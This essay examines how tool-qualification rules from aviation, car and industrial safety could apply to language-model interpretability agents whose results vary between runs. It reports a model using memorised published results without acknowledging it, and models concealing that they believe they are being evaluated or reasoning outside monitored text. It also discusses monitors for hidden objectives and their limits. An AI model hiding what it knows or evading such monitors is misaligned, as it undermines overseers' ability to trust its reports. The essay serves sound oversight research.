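# Qualifying language-model tools whose results vary between runs

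## What tool qualification is and what a language-model interpreter does

Tool qualification is a procedure from safety-critical engineering. Before the builders of an aircraft, car or chemical plant rely on a software tool's unchecked output, they gather documented evidence that the tool is fit for one specific use. The tool might generate code from a diagram or search code for forbidden constructions. It is not part of the finished product, but a mistake in it can put a fault into the product or let an existing fault through. Aviation, the car industry and general industrial safety therefore each have written rules on how much evidence a tool needs.

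Researchers have recently begun to use interpretability agents, which are language models that run experiments on another model, the target model, and report in words what the target model computes or what behaviour it hides. Anyone who wants to rely on such a report without redoing the work is in the same position as an aircraft builder who wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it. The existing qualification rules do not fit this case well, because they assume that a tool that passed its tests will keep behaving as it did in them. An interpretability agent can give different answers on different runs even if nobody has changed it.

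### What qualification has to show

In civil aviation the main text is DO-178C, the guidance on airborne software that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, reconstructed the argument that both documents leave implicit. They quote the aim that a tool should provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates. If a checker replaces an engineer who used to read the code line by line, the company seeking certification need only show that the checker is as dependable as that engineer. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool document written when it was new, explains that the committee took this approach because it thought tools could be more reliable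 than people at some kinds of analysis, and wanted to encourage their use where the assurance existed.

The evidence depends on a document called the tool operational requirements, which states what the tool must do for its user, in what environment and within what limits. Testers compare the tool's behaviour with this document. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, the requirements must be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the activity it replaces. They have to cover only the functions the user needs, not everything the tool can do.

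Because a tool can satisfy badly written requirements, DO-330 also calls for validation, which Pothon describes in two steps. The user first checks whether the requirements are complete and relevant to the claim that the tool is to support. The user then runs the tool in its working environment to confirm that it meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones. Holloway and Graydon find that some supporting duties apply even at the lowest level of rigour. Developers must use only authorised releases of the tool, an independent reviewer must confirm that the work followed the approved plans, and someone must check whether any of the tool's known problems undermines the requirements.

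A qualification also applies to only one system, the one whose certification plan states that the tool will be used. Pothon lists the conditions under which a second project can reuse the evidence for an unchanged tool: the same version, the same operational requirements and environment, and a level of rigour no higher than before. If the user upgrades the workstation, someone has to analyse which checks need repeating, and if the developer changes the tool, the analysis has to identify what needs verifying again. LDRA adds that general product approvals do not help, because the authorities judge tools project by project.

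### How three industries grade their tools

How much evidence a tool needs depends on the damage an error in it could do. The three main schemes measure that damage differently.

| Field and standard | What the grade depends on | Grades | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C with DO-330 | What a tool error could do to the airborne software, and how critical that software is | TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5 | More objectives, and more independent checking, towards TQL-1 |
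| Cars: ISO 26262 | Tool impact (TI1, TI2) and confidence in error detection (TD1 to TD3) | TCL1 to TCL3 | No qualification at TCL1; qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 |
| General industrial safety: IEC 61508 | Whether the tool's output can reach the running code, or the tool can only miss a defect in it | T1 to T3 | Documentation and an assessment for T2 and T3; for T3 also evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

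The aviation scheme first gives the airborne software a level from A, where misbehaviour could have the worst effects, down to E, where tools need no qualification. DO-178C then sorts tools by three criteria. A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, could insert an error, so it needs TQL-1 on level A software, falling to TQL-4 on level D. A tool that could only fail to detect an error, such as a program that compares source code with a coding standard, needs TQL-5 on every level from A to D. The remaining criterion covers a verification tool whose results are also used to justify dropping another check. Such a tool needs TQL-4 on levels A and B and TQL-5 on levels C and D. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several verification filters in succession, and using a tool this way removes one of them.

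The same program can therefore fall under different grades depending on what its user claims for it. Suppose an AI developer has an interpretability agent search a new model for hidden behaviour. If the agent's search is one of several, the agent resembles the coding-standard checker. If the developer uses a clean report from the agent to justify skipping a round of adversarial testing by people, the agent has removed a check.

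The qualification level matters a good deal for a language model because higher levels require evidence from inside the tool. At TQL-5, all the main objectives concern the user's side, and Pothon points out that a buyer can qualify a commercial tool at this level without any development data from its vendor. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, TQL-3 requires the tool's source code and tests that exercise every statement of it, and TQL-1 also requires a finer measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic. This kind of evidence has no obvious counterpart for a language model, because most of the model's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, which contain no statements for a test to cover.

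*ISO 26262 Essentials*, by Iskande, sets out the two questions engineers ask about a tool under the car industry's scheme. The first is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to reveal one. The second is how confident the engineers can be that they would prevent or catch the bad output. A tool that can do no such harm, or whose errors they would almost certainly catch, is classed as TCL1 and needs no qualification. Engineers can therefore avoid having to qualify a tool by checking its output well enough. For other tools, the standard recommends four methods: a record of earlier use for the same purpose under comparable conditions, an assessment of the supplier's development process, validation by testing, and development of the tool under a safety standard.

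IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, classifies tools by type. A text editor is in class T1, a program that measures test coverage is in T2, and a compiler is in T3.

### How a language model produces text

A conventional checker follows fixed rules from input to verdict. A language model arrives at its report by a long series of weighted random choices. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

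p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the operator sets. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

If a vocabulary has just three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the top-scoring token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At 2, the top-scoring token drops to 51%. Its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, and setting the temperature to zero instructs the software to always pick that token. Runs can differ even then, because hardware and server load can change the scores slightly. A single different token may be harmless, such as a synonym, but each later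 token depends on all the text before it, so an early difference can change the rest of the text.

### One run of an interpretability agent

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a stopping rule. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 and described in detail how it works. They gave it the task of explaining individual components of smaller language models, mostly attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

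One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the target model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads involved, and the agent has to find out what a given head contributes. It starts with 20 such sentences and ready-made measurements on ten of them, which show where the head attends and which words the target's intermediate states point towards.

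The agent then works in rounds. In each round, it reviews the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and specifies the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments on the target model and returns the results. The most informative kind of experiment is activation patching, in which the program runs the target on one sentence but replaces the head's output with its output on a different sentence. If the target's prediction changes, the head was carrying information that affected the prediction. The agent also writes its own test sentences. To see whether a head responds only to acts of giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".

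The agent revises its hypotheses as the results support some and weaken others. The run ends when the agent issues a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. The agent's finding is a short description of what the component does, with a summary of the main evidence. On average, the agent used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 calls to the experimental tools per component.

All of this is sampled text, including the choice of experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that at each of 14 calls the model had a 95% chance of choosing the same experiment as in an earlier run. The chance of the two runs matching at every call would be 0.95^14, or about 49%. Runs that use different experiments can still reach the same finding, so this figure doesn't estimate how often findings disagree. Haklay and colleagues note that the outputs of such systems can vary substantially across runs. They analysed each component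 three times and averaged the scores. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but an engineer using the tool may have only one report.

Their scores also show how hard it is to judge whether a finding is correct. The agent looked competitive when compared with explanations that human experts had published for six tasks, but in at least one case the published answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, and a wider check on 150 texts found that the previous token drew the most attention in only 42% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 also showed signs of having memorised the published results on at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Scoring an agent on published cases may therefore measure its recall, which would not help it interpret a model that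 nobody has studied yet.

### Why anyone would want to qualify such an agent

The strongest reason is to use the agent's findings as evidence in a safety case. Holloway and Graydon adopt the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. They omit the original definition's words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" because a document can be intended as a safety case and have none of these qualities. Such an argument needs a warrant, which is the reason the evidence supports the conclusion. It also rests on assumptions that are stated but not defended.

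For an AI model, the conclusion might be that the model pursues no hidden objective when it works on its developer's code. The evidence might be forty reports in which an interpretability agent found no such objective. An agent that couldn't detect hidden objectives would produce the same reports, so the warrant has to be that this agent would probably have found one if it existed. Qualification exists to support this kind of claim about a tool.

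Developers and overseers have practical reasons to want this sort of evidence. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan from the AI oversight organisation Transluce, lists questions people would like to ask an assistant about another model, such as whether the model has an objective it would not admit to if asked. The plan requires that people can "justifiably trust" how the assistant reaches its answers. Reading what a model writes is becoming a weaker substitute for this evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

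Tools that describe a model's internal states in words are already used in safety work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to do this. One turns an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's state at some point in a text, into a description. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. In the Claude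 audit, the researchers corroborated the tool's output by independent methods, which they would not have to do with a qualified tool.

Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In aviation terms, they are an extra check and do not justify removing an existing one. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

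### From tested runs to future runs

Qualification evidence comes from past runs, but the engineer relies on a future run, usually on a case that was not in the tests. Past results support trust in that run only if the engineer uses the same tool that the testers examined and it behaves in use as it did under test.

A conventional code checker can meet both conditions. LDRA supplies its customers with sample code, test cases and expected results, and the customers run the tests on their actual installation. As long as the version and environment stay fixed, a case that passed will normally pass again. It remains uncertain how the checker will handle code unlike anything in the test suite.

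With an interpretability agent, it is harder to pin down exactly which tool was tested, because the testers examined a configuration made up of the model's weights, prompts, scaffold, settings, and serving software and hardware. A team that rents the model over the internet controls only some of these. Even if they all stayed the same, the agent's results on the same test cases could vary between runs. Suppose the agent correctly names a test model's hidden behaviour in a single run. That result does little to distinguish an agent that succeeds on that model 95 times in 100 from one that succeeds 50 times in 100, because the second would still pass half the time. An engineer who uses the agent next month could therefore get a different result.

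## Deciding whether the tool must be qualified or its output can be checked

Findings that change from run to run are dangerous only if someone relies on them unchecked. If a trustworthy check catches every wrong finding before anyone uses it, the engineer is relying on the check, and the agent doesn't need to be qualified. So the engineer first has to determine whether such a check exists, which depends on what the agent has reported.

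### The exemption for verified output

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it intends to rely on the tool's output without full manual verification. This applies even to tools that use rigorous methods. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses formal logic to search source code for faults, developers can use the program as an aid as long as someone independently checks its results. They must qualify it to use it as a verification tool in a certified aircraft project. Each release that changes its capabilities may require a new qualification, which is a heavy burden for a research tool under active development.

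In September 2026, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, extended the rule to AI in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The paper recommended a risk-based filter for deciding whether an AI-based tool needs qualification (EASA, 2026). A tool may not need it if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. For an interpretability agent, rechecking one report in ten would not be full verification, and having the agent review its own reports would not be independent verification. The paper is not binding, because EASA offered it as a contribution to international exchange.

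EASA's longer guidance is still a proposal, published on 3 June 2026 as Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper and open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that large language models are in scope and that EASA is cautiously open to off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. EASA also accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system, and it asks developers to declare the conditions the system can handle. An engineer could do the same in an agent's operational requirements, for example by listing the kinds of target model and hidden behaviour the agent is meant to cover. The September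 paper is a more direct guide to whether a tool needs qualification at all.

A draft international specification, ISO/IEC 22440, explicitly covers AI tools. Its first part covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body. That part also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling*, a set of June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA, a project that promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The comment period for the third part, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. ELISA's slides also list a separate aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026. Until these texts are final, an engineer has to work from the existing exemption and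 EASA's reading of it.

### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

For some tasks, verifying every output in full takes far less work than doing the task again. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Suppose an engineer needs to know that a braking routine never divides by zero. A language model searches for a proof, possibly failing many times, and writes it in a formal language, in which every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a small set of fixed rules. A separate program, the proof checker, then mechanically checks each line and accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules.

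The prover's randomness then has no effect on safety. If it produces a valid proof in only 10% of its runs, the checker rejects the other 90%. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 30 runs is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Two successful runs may produce different proofs, and either is acceptable. An unreliable prover wastes computing time, but a false conclusion can get through only if the checker is faulty or the engineer asked for a proof of the wrong statement. The second risk is easy to underestimate. For example, a proof that a braking routine never divides by zero does not show that the routine will stop the car.

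The engineer still has to qualify the checker, because it replaces a reviewer's work. But a proof checker can be a short program that returns the same result for the same proof every time, and the existing rules suit such programs well. Like the coding-standard checker, it would normally fall under TQL-5.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends, as a general guideline, letting a language model act autonomously mainly where verifying a result is much easier than producing it. The paper argues that where checking is as hard as producing, the check depends on human judgment and the model is only an assistant.

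### Checking an explanation of a component

An engineer can turn an interpretability agent's written finding into tests if the finding is precise. Suppose the agent reports that an attention head attends to the name that occurs only once in a sentence and copies it to the output. The engineer can write 200 sentences that the agent never saw, mark the name that fits the rule in each, and count how often the head attends most strongly to that name. The engineer can also use activation patching to replace the head's output with its output from a sentence about different people. If the rule is right, the target model's prediction should shift towards the new name. Ordinary scripts can run both tests, and the results don't depend on how the agent arrived at its rule.

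These tests need a pass mark, and it is not obvious where to set it. Haklay and colleagues use the case of a supposed previous-token head to point out that a component may show a pattern on some inputs and not on others, which makes any single description of it ambiguous. An engineer who picks the pass mark after seeing the result can make almost any description pass or fail.

Many findings are also too imprecise for a script to test. Another check is to compare the agent's explanations with those of human experts, as Haklay and colleagues did. They used six published analyses of circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a particular task. In each analysis, the experts had described what the components did and grouped those that did the same job. The tasks included completing sentences about giving, forming acronyms and tracking which object is in which box.

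Claude Opus 4.1 sorted the explanations from each of the agent's three runs into groups five times, giving fifteen groupings per task. A second language model, GPT-5, judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The score was the share of components that it matched correctly. The researchers also scored the groupings without a judge, by pairing the agent's groups with the experts' groups so that as many components as possible agreed.

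The agent usually fell short of a perfect match, and a much simpler "one-shot" system did about as well. In that system, Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results, wrote its explanation in a single pass, and could not run more experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the scores could not measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses an advantage, and they criticise the comparison because it covers only final answers.

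Another problem was that Claude already remembered the circuit for the giving sentences. When the researchers asked about it without letting Claude run any experiments, Claude listed the individual heads by layer and number and described what each did. Someone reading its reports could easily have missed this, because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect. On the box-tracking task, Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published result but guessed a similar algorithm. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit for the giving sentences.

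To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the true results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at the lower noise levels and dropped substantially once α rose above 0.7. The agent was therefore using the experiments, because noise would not have affected pure recall. Accuracy may have held at the lower noise levels because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it recovered the true pattern from partly corrupted data.

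Comparison with experts can't serve as the routine check in any case, because an engineer who already had the experts' answer would not need the agent. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no such answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the target model's behaviour largely unchanged. Each head has a part that determines which positions it attends to (KQ) and a part that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each part separately for every pair of heads, on 40 examples per task, and measured the change in the target's next-token probabilities with a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The distance between two heads is

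dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group, which the researchers measured with the silhouette score. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The score is close to 1 for a head that clearly belongs in its group and negative for one closer to another group. The table gives the averages over all heads for the five tasks the researchers scored.

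| Task and target model | Heads | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving sentences, GPT-2 Small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Giving sentences, Pythia-160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking, LLaMA-7B | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

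The agent's average run scored below the experts on every task, but its best run beat them on three of the five. An engineer could therefore run the agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest score, without knowing the right answer. This resembles pairing a prover with a proof checker, but the check is much weaker. On four tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On Pythia-160M there was practically no relationship. The score also doesn't depend on the wording of the explanations, so it would be the same if the agent grouped the right heads together but described their job wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

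### When the agent reports that it found nothing

All of these checks start from a specific claim, such as one about a head or a rule. Some reports of hidden behaviour are just as specific. Suppose the agent reports that a target model inserts security flaws into code whenever the request mentions a certain company. The engineer can send the target a few hundred requests with and without the company's name and count the flaws. It doesn't matter that another run of the agent might have missed the behaviour. If the report is false, the engineer loses only the time needed to refute it. The test can confirm what the target does, but not whether the agent was right about the reason.

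When the agent reports that it found no hidden behaviour, the engineer has no example to run. A single example confirms that a model misbehaves on some input, but the claim that it never misbehaves covers every input in scope. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10^94 different 20-token prompts are possible. A proof can sometimes settle such a claim about a short program, but "has no hidden objective" has no agreed formal statement to prove.

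The engineer can still read the record of the run, which would show if the agent stopped after two experiments, but not if it searched diligently in the wrong places. Running the agent again might help if it missed the behaviour by chance, but not if it cannot detect that kind of behaviour.

The exemption therefore covers findings that raise an alarm, but not those a developer would most like to use in a safety case. To use those, the developer has to qualify the agent and show how often it finds hidden behaviours when they are present.

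### Using a second language model as the judge

A developer might use another language model to do the checking, as Haklay and colleagues did when they scored explanations with GPT-5. If this judge replaces a human reviewer in deciding whether each finding is good enough to use, it needs qualification under the same rule as the agent, unless someone verifies its verdicts. Its output can also vary between runs. A judge from a different model family may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but the developer would have to measure how many fewer. Mandl and colleagues leave open when a probabilistic check can reliably contain another model's variation.

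The rules differ slightly if the developer uses the judge only to score the agent's qualification tests. *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2017), an information paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains how DO-330 treats tools used to build or test other tools. Developers qualifying a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also qualify any tool that replaces one of the required processes "without its output verified", but this requirement does not apply at TQL-5.

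An interpretability agent at TQL-5 could therefore pass its tests based on scores from an unqualified judge. The risk is small when the judge only compares a number with an expected number, but much larger when it has to decide whether two paragraphs describe the same mechanism, especially if it has already read the published answer. Even a developer who follows the rule exactly should have people check a sample of the judge's scores.

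### Containing the variation instead of removing it

Mandl and colleagues handle varying output with what they call controlled non-determinism, which lets a language model's work vary freely inside a bounded part of the process but requires a check on everything that leaves it. Their main example is a coding agent. Before it starts, the engineers list the properties of the result that later steps depend on, written π, and the conditions C that those properties must meet. They also record the prompt, model version and settings. The agent then works on a copy that has no official standing, and an exit check accepts the result y only if π(y) satisfies C. Two results with the same π are equivalent for the process, even if their code differs.

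In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. Its work must meet seven conditions, including that the existing tests still pass, that it adds no unapproved library, and that it doesn't alter the acceptance tests. Of three hypothetical runs, the first and third pass with different code. The check rejects the second because it uses an unapproved library, even though the code may work.

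Mandl and colleagues point out that the requirement in their example doesn't specify whether account numbers in lower-case letters are valid, so one accepted version might allow them and another reject them. The exit check protects only the properties that someone has listed, and the paper offers no general method for choosing them. The proposal is also conceptual, and nobody has yet measured whether the arrangement makes real projects more stable.

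An interpretability team could use the same scheme for positive findings. The conditions might require that the recorded prompts trigger the behaviour at a stated rate and that an intervention has the predicted effect. If the agent reports finding nothing wrong, the conditions could cover only the procedure, such as which experiments the agent ran and whether it finished them. The exit check would then confirm that a search took place, but not that its conclusion was right. Mandl and colleagues also sort tasks by whether the effect of a result can be undone. For results that are hard to check and have irreversible effects, they recommend human approval or no language model at all. Publishing a model's weights because an agent found nothing wrong with them would be such a case.

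Speakers at ELISA's June 2026 workshop in London also called for human approval. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement. Charrier argued that probabilistic results do not fit the predictability expected for qualification, and concluded that "we need a human in the loop" until the standards change. According to ELISA's recap of the workshop, the working assumption is to use AI under human supervision without claiming credit for its output. This is consistent with the existing exemption, but it gives up much of the benefit of a qualified tool, since people must still do the checking that the tool might have replaced.

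*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool used at NVIDIA that is meant to save some of the effort of reviewing requirements. It uses language models to review the software requirements of DriveOS, a vehicle operating system. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing every pair of project documents would involve tens of millions of comparisons and take tens of thousands of engineering days. The tool flags possible defects but cannot edit the requirements. Of its eight processing phases, five are deterministic, two are mixed and one depends mainly on language models. The designers prefer false alarms to missed defects because an unnecessary second look takes little effort.

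Di Miscio and Saracino expect the tool to be classed as TCL1 under the car industry's scheme, which would exempt it from qualification. They accept that it could mask an error (TI2), but claim high confidence that safeguards in the tool, the workflow and later activities would prevent or catch its mistakes (TD1). They also say the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate.

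The claim of high confidence is easier to defend for false alarms than for missed defects. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm, but a missed defect produces no alert, so a reviewer will catch it only by reading the requirements about as carefully as before. Di Miscio and Saracino themselves list complacency and excessive trust in automation among the risks. EASA likewise warns in its September paper that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and asks that the person have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and the ability to override the system.

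Human review would catch even less with an interpretability agent. Someone who doubts the NVIDIA tool can read the requirements themselves, but someone who doubts a clean report about a language model can't read the answer off billions of weights and has only the agent's account of its experiments. To claim TD1 for such an agent, a developer would need other methods that would probably expose any hidden behaviour the agent missed, such as adversarial testing by people or monitoring after release. The developer also couldn't cut back those methods on the basis of the agent's report, because they are the reason for leaving the agent unqualified.

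## Deciding what kind of repeatability is required

A developer who does want to cut back those other methods has to qualify the agent. People who say this is impossible usually argue that qualification requires determinism, which language models lack. The strength of that argument depends on what they mean by "determinism", because regulators and engineers have used the word in more than one sense.

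### DO-178B and the FAA's reading of it

The objection goes back to DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C. DO-178B allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools, which it defined as tools that produce the same output for the same input data in the same environment. The rule applied to both code generators and code checkers. Read literally, it required strict determinism, meaning that the output must match exactly when an engineer reruns the tool on the same input.

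In June 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told its certification staff to read the rule less literally. Paragraph 9-6d of the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003) keeps the rule but describes its usual interpretation, that the same apparent input must always lead to exactly the same output, as "often too restrictive". The FAA instead wanted engineers to establish that they can determine whether the output is correct. Under this correctness-based determinism, engineers should treat a tool as deterministic if they can show, by any appropriate method of verification, that all possible variations of the output from a given input are correct.

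The FAA gives the example of a diagram-drawing tool that stores the meaning of each diagram in data tables. Its output depends partly on the order of the table entries, which the user can't control, so an engineer who draws the same diagram twice may get two different files. The restrictive interpretation would rule out qualifying this tool, but the FAA's interpretation may allow it because engineers can still establish that the output is correct.

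The paragraph also contains the claim that this "results in a bounded problem", but no explanation of the phrase. The diagram tool illustrates one possible meaning. A table with ten entries has 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to test individually, but the engineers know that only the order varies. They can therefore cover every file the tool could produce with a single argument that the order has no meaning. They don't have to find out why the entries came out in a particular order, or stop the order from varying.

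The FAA's interpretation applies only if the variation is beyond the user's control, the variation does not harm the intended use of the output, and someone presents the case that the output is correct. A language-model agent might fail the first condition, because its user sets the temperature and so controls part of the variation.

The FAA also made an exception for tools that affect the final executable image, the program file engineers load into the aircraft's computer. Generating that file must still meet the restrictive interpretation. An interpretability agent only writes reports, so the exception would not normally cover it, but it could by accident. Elsewhere in the order, the FAA describes a tool that inserts extra code into a program for testing and removes it afterwards. It looks like a verification tool, but without a further check nobody knows whether it restored the original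 code correctly. An agent that swaps a target model's weights to test a hypothesis creates the same risk if it works on the copy the developer will release. The developer can avoid this by giving the agent a disposable copy.

### Trying to demonstrate determinism

In *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007) looked at how companies dealt with the rule that tools must be deterministic. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy. Companies told the researchers that they didn't know how to show that a tool was deterministic, and the researchers concluded that the requirement did not appear to be realistically testable. Most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise the requirement. The evidence is thin because the 2002 surveys drew only 42 responses.

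One difficulty was deciding what counts as the tool. A program on an ordinary workstation calls routines in the operating system and shares the machine with other programs. If those routines are part of the tool, engineers have to verify them too. One respondent thought the tool's internal behaviour didn't matter as long as the generated code was right, even if the tool took an hour instead of a few minutes or crashed while someone was entering data.

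It was also unclear what counts as the output. Suppose a code generator writes two different programs from the same design, and both compute the same results. The tool has produced two outputs if the output is the program's text, but only one if it is the program's behaviour. Kornecki and colleagues note that whether the tool is repeatable depends on this choice.

Kornecki and colleagues also tried to express determinism mathematically, by treating the tool as a function f that turns an input x into an output y = f(x). The most restrictive definition, they say, is a bijection, in which every possible output comes from exactly one input. DO-178B requires much less. It requires only that one input never has two outputs, which is true of any function. A code checker that returns "pass" for thousands of different programs is not a bijection, but it can still be deterministic. The FAA's diagram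 tool fails DO-178B's test if y is the file it writes. For their own research, they rejected the FAA's interpretation and kept the strict one.

Tool vendors offered more practical evidence. One vendor's tool sorted the blocks of a design by name, so the generated code did not depend on how the user had built the design. To support this, the vendor cited more than 6,000 past designs, which had tested the tool only implicitly. Another vendor relied on non-regression tests, which check that results have not changed since an earlier run. Both methods show only that nobody saw the output vary in a sample of runs, so even for conventional tools the evidence for strict determinism was partly statistical.

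Some companies preferred the term "predictability". If this only means that someone can foretell the output, it is the same as determinism. Kornecki and colleagues thought the word meant something more useful, a measurable property that comes in degrees. They suggested that it might suit future guidelines better, but someone would first have to define how much is enough.

### What became of the rule

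In July 2013, the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* recognised DO-178C and DO-330 as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for certification engineers, shows that the committee replaced the old section on tools and moved the detailed requirements to DO-330. Its entries on tool qualification don't mention determinism, so they don't show whether the committee dropped the determinism rule or moved it.

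The FAA withdrew its own interpretation as well in March 2018, when its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, deleted chapters 5 to 16 of the earlier order, including the chapter on tools. The FAA said it had either moved the topics to two advisory circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, or removed them, but it did not list which topics went where. The 2003 paragraph still shows how a regulator reasoned about tools whose output varies, but an applicant can't rely on it as current policy.

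The present rules may be no stricter, at least for tools that can only miss an error. Pothon reports that the committee did not want TQL-5 to "raise the bar" above what DO-178B required of verification tools. Seven user objectives make up most of that level, and none of them is about determinism. The operational requirements could still make determinism necessary, for example by stating that the tool will always give the same output.

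Regulators have also loosened the definition of determinism for airborne computers with multicore processors. According to Rapita Systems, an aerospace supplier, nobody can demonstrate determinism in DO-178C's sense for these computers. The regulators' guidance therefore uses the definition in DO-297, which is "the ability to produce a predictable outcome" within a specific period of time and with repeatability. This guidance covers computers on the aircraft, not the tools that engineers use on the ground, so it doesn't settle the question for an interpretability agent. An aviation team would have to check the wording of DO-330 and agree on an interpretation with its certification authority before testing starts.

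The car and general industrial standards, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, are less of an obstacle because neither restricts qualification to deterministic tools. To validate a tool under ISO 26262, engineers identify its version and configuration, show that it meets the requirements for its purpose, and analyse any wrong outputs that appear. Under IEC 61508, each new version of a tool needs qualification. In principle, a T3 tool's specification could include a permitted error rate, though an assessor would still have to accept the figure. ISO 26262's option of relying on a record of earlier use would be weaker, because earlier results are a poor guide to the next run if the tool's behaviour varies.

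### Repeatability and reproducibility

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, a standard glossary of measurement science, has more precise terms for how closely results agree. It defines repeatability as the closeness of results when the same operators measure the same or a similar object with the same procedure and instrument, at the same place and within a short time. It defines reproducibility as the closeness of results when the places, operators and instruments differ.

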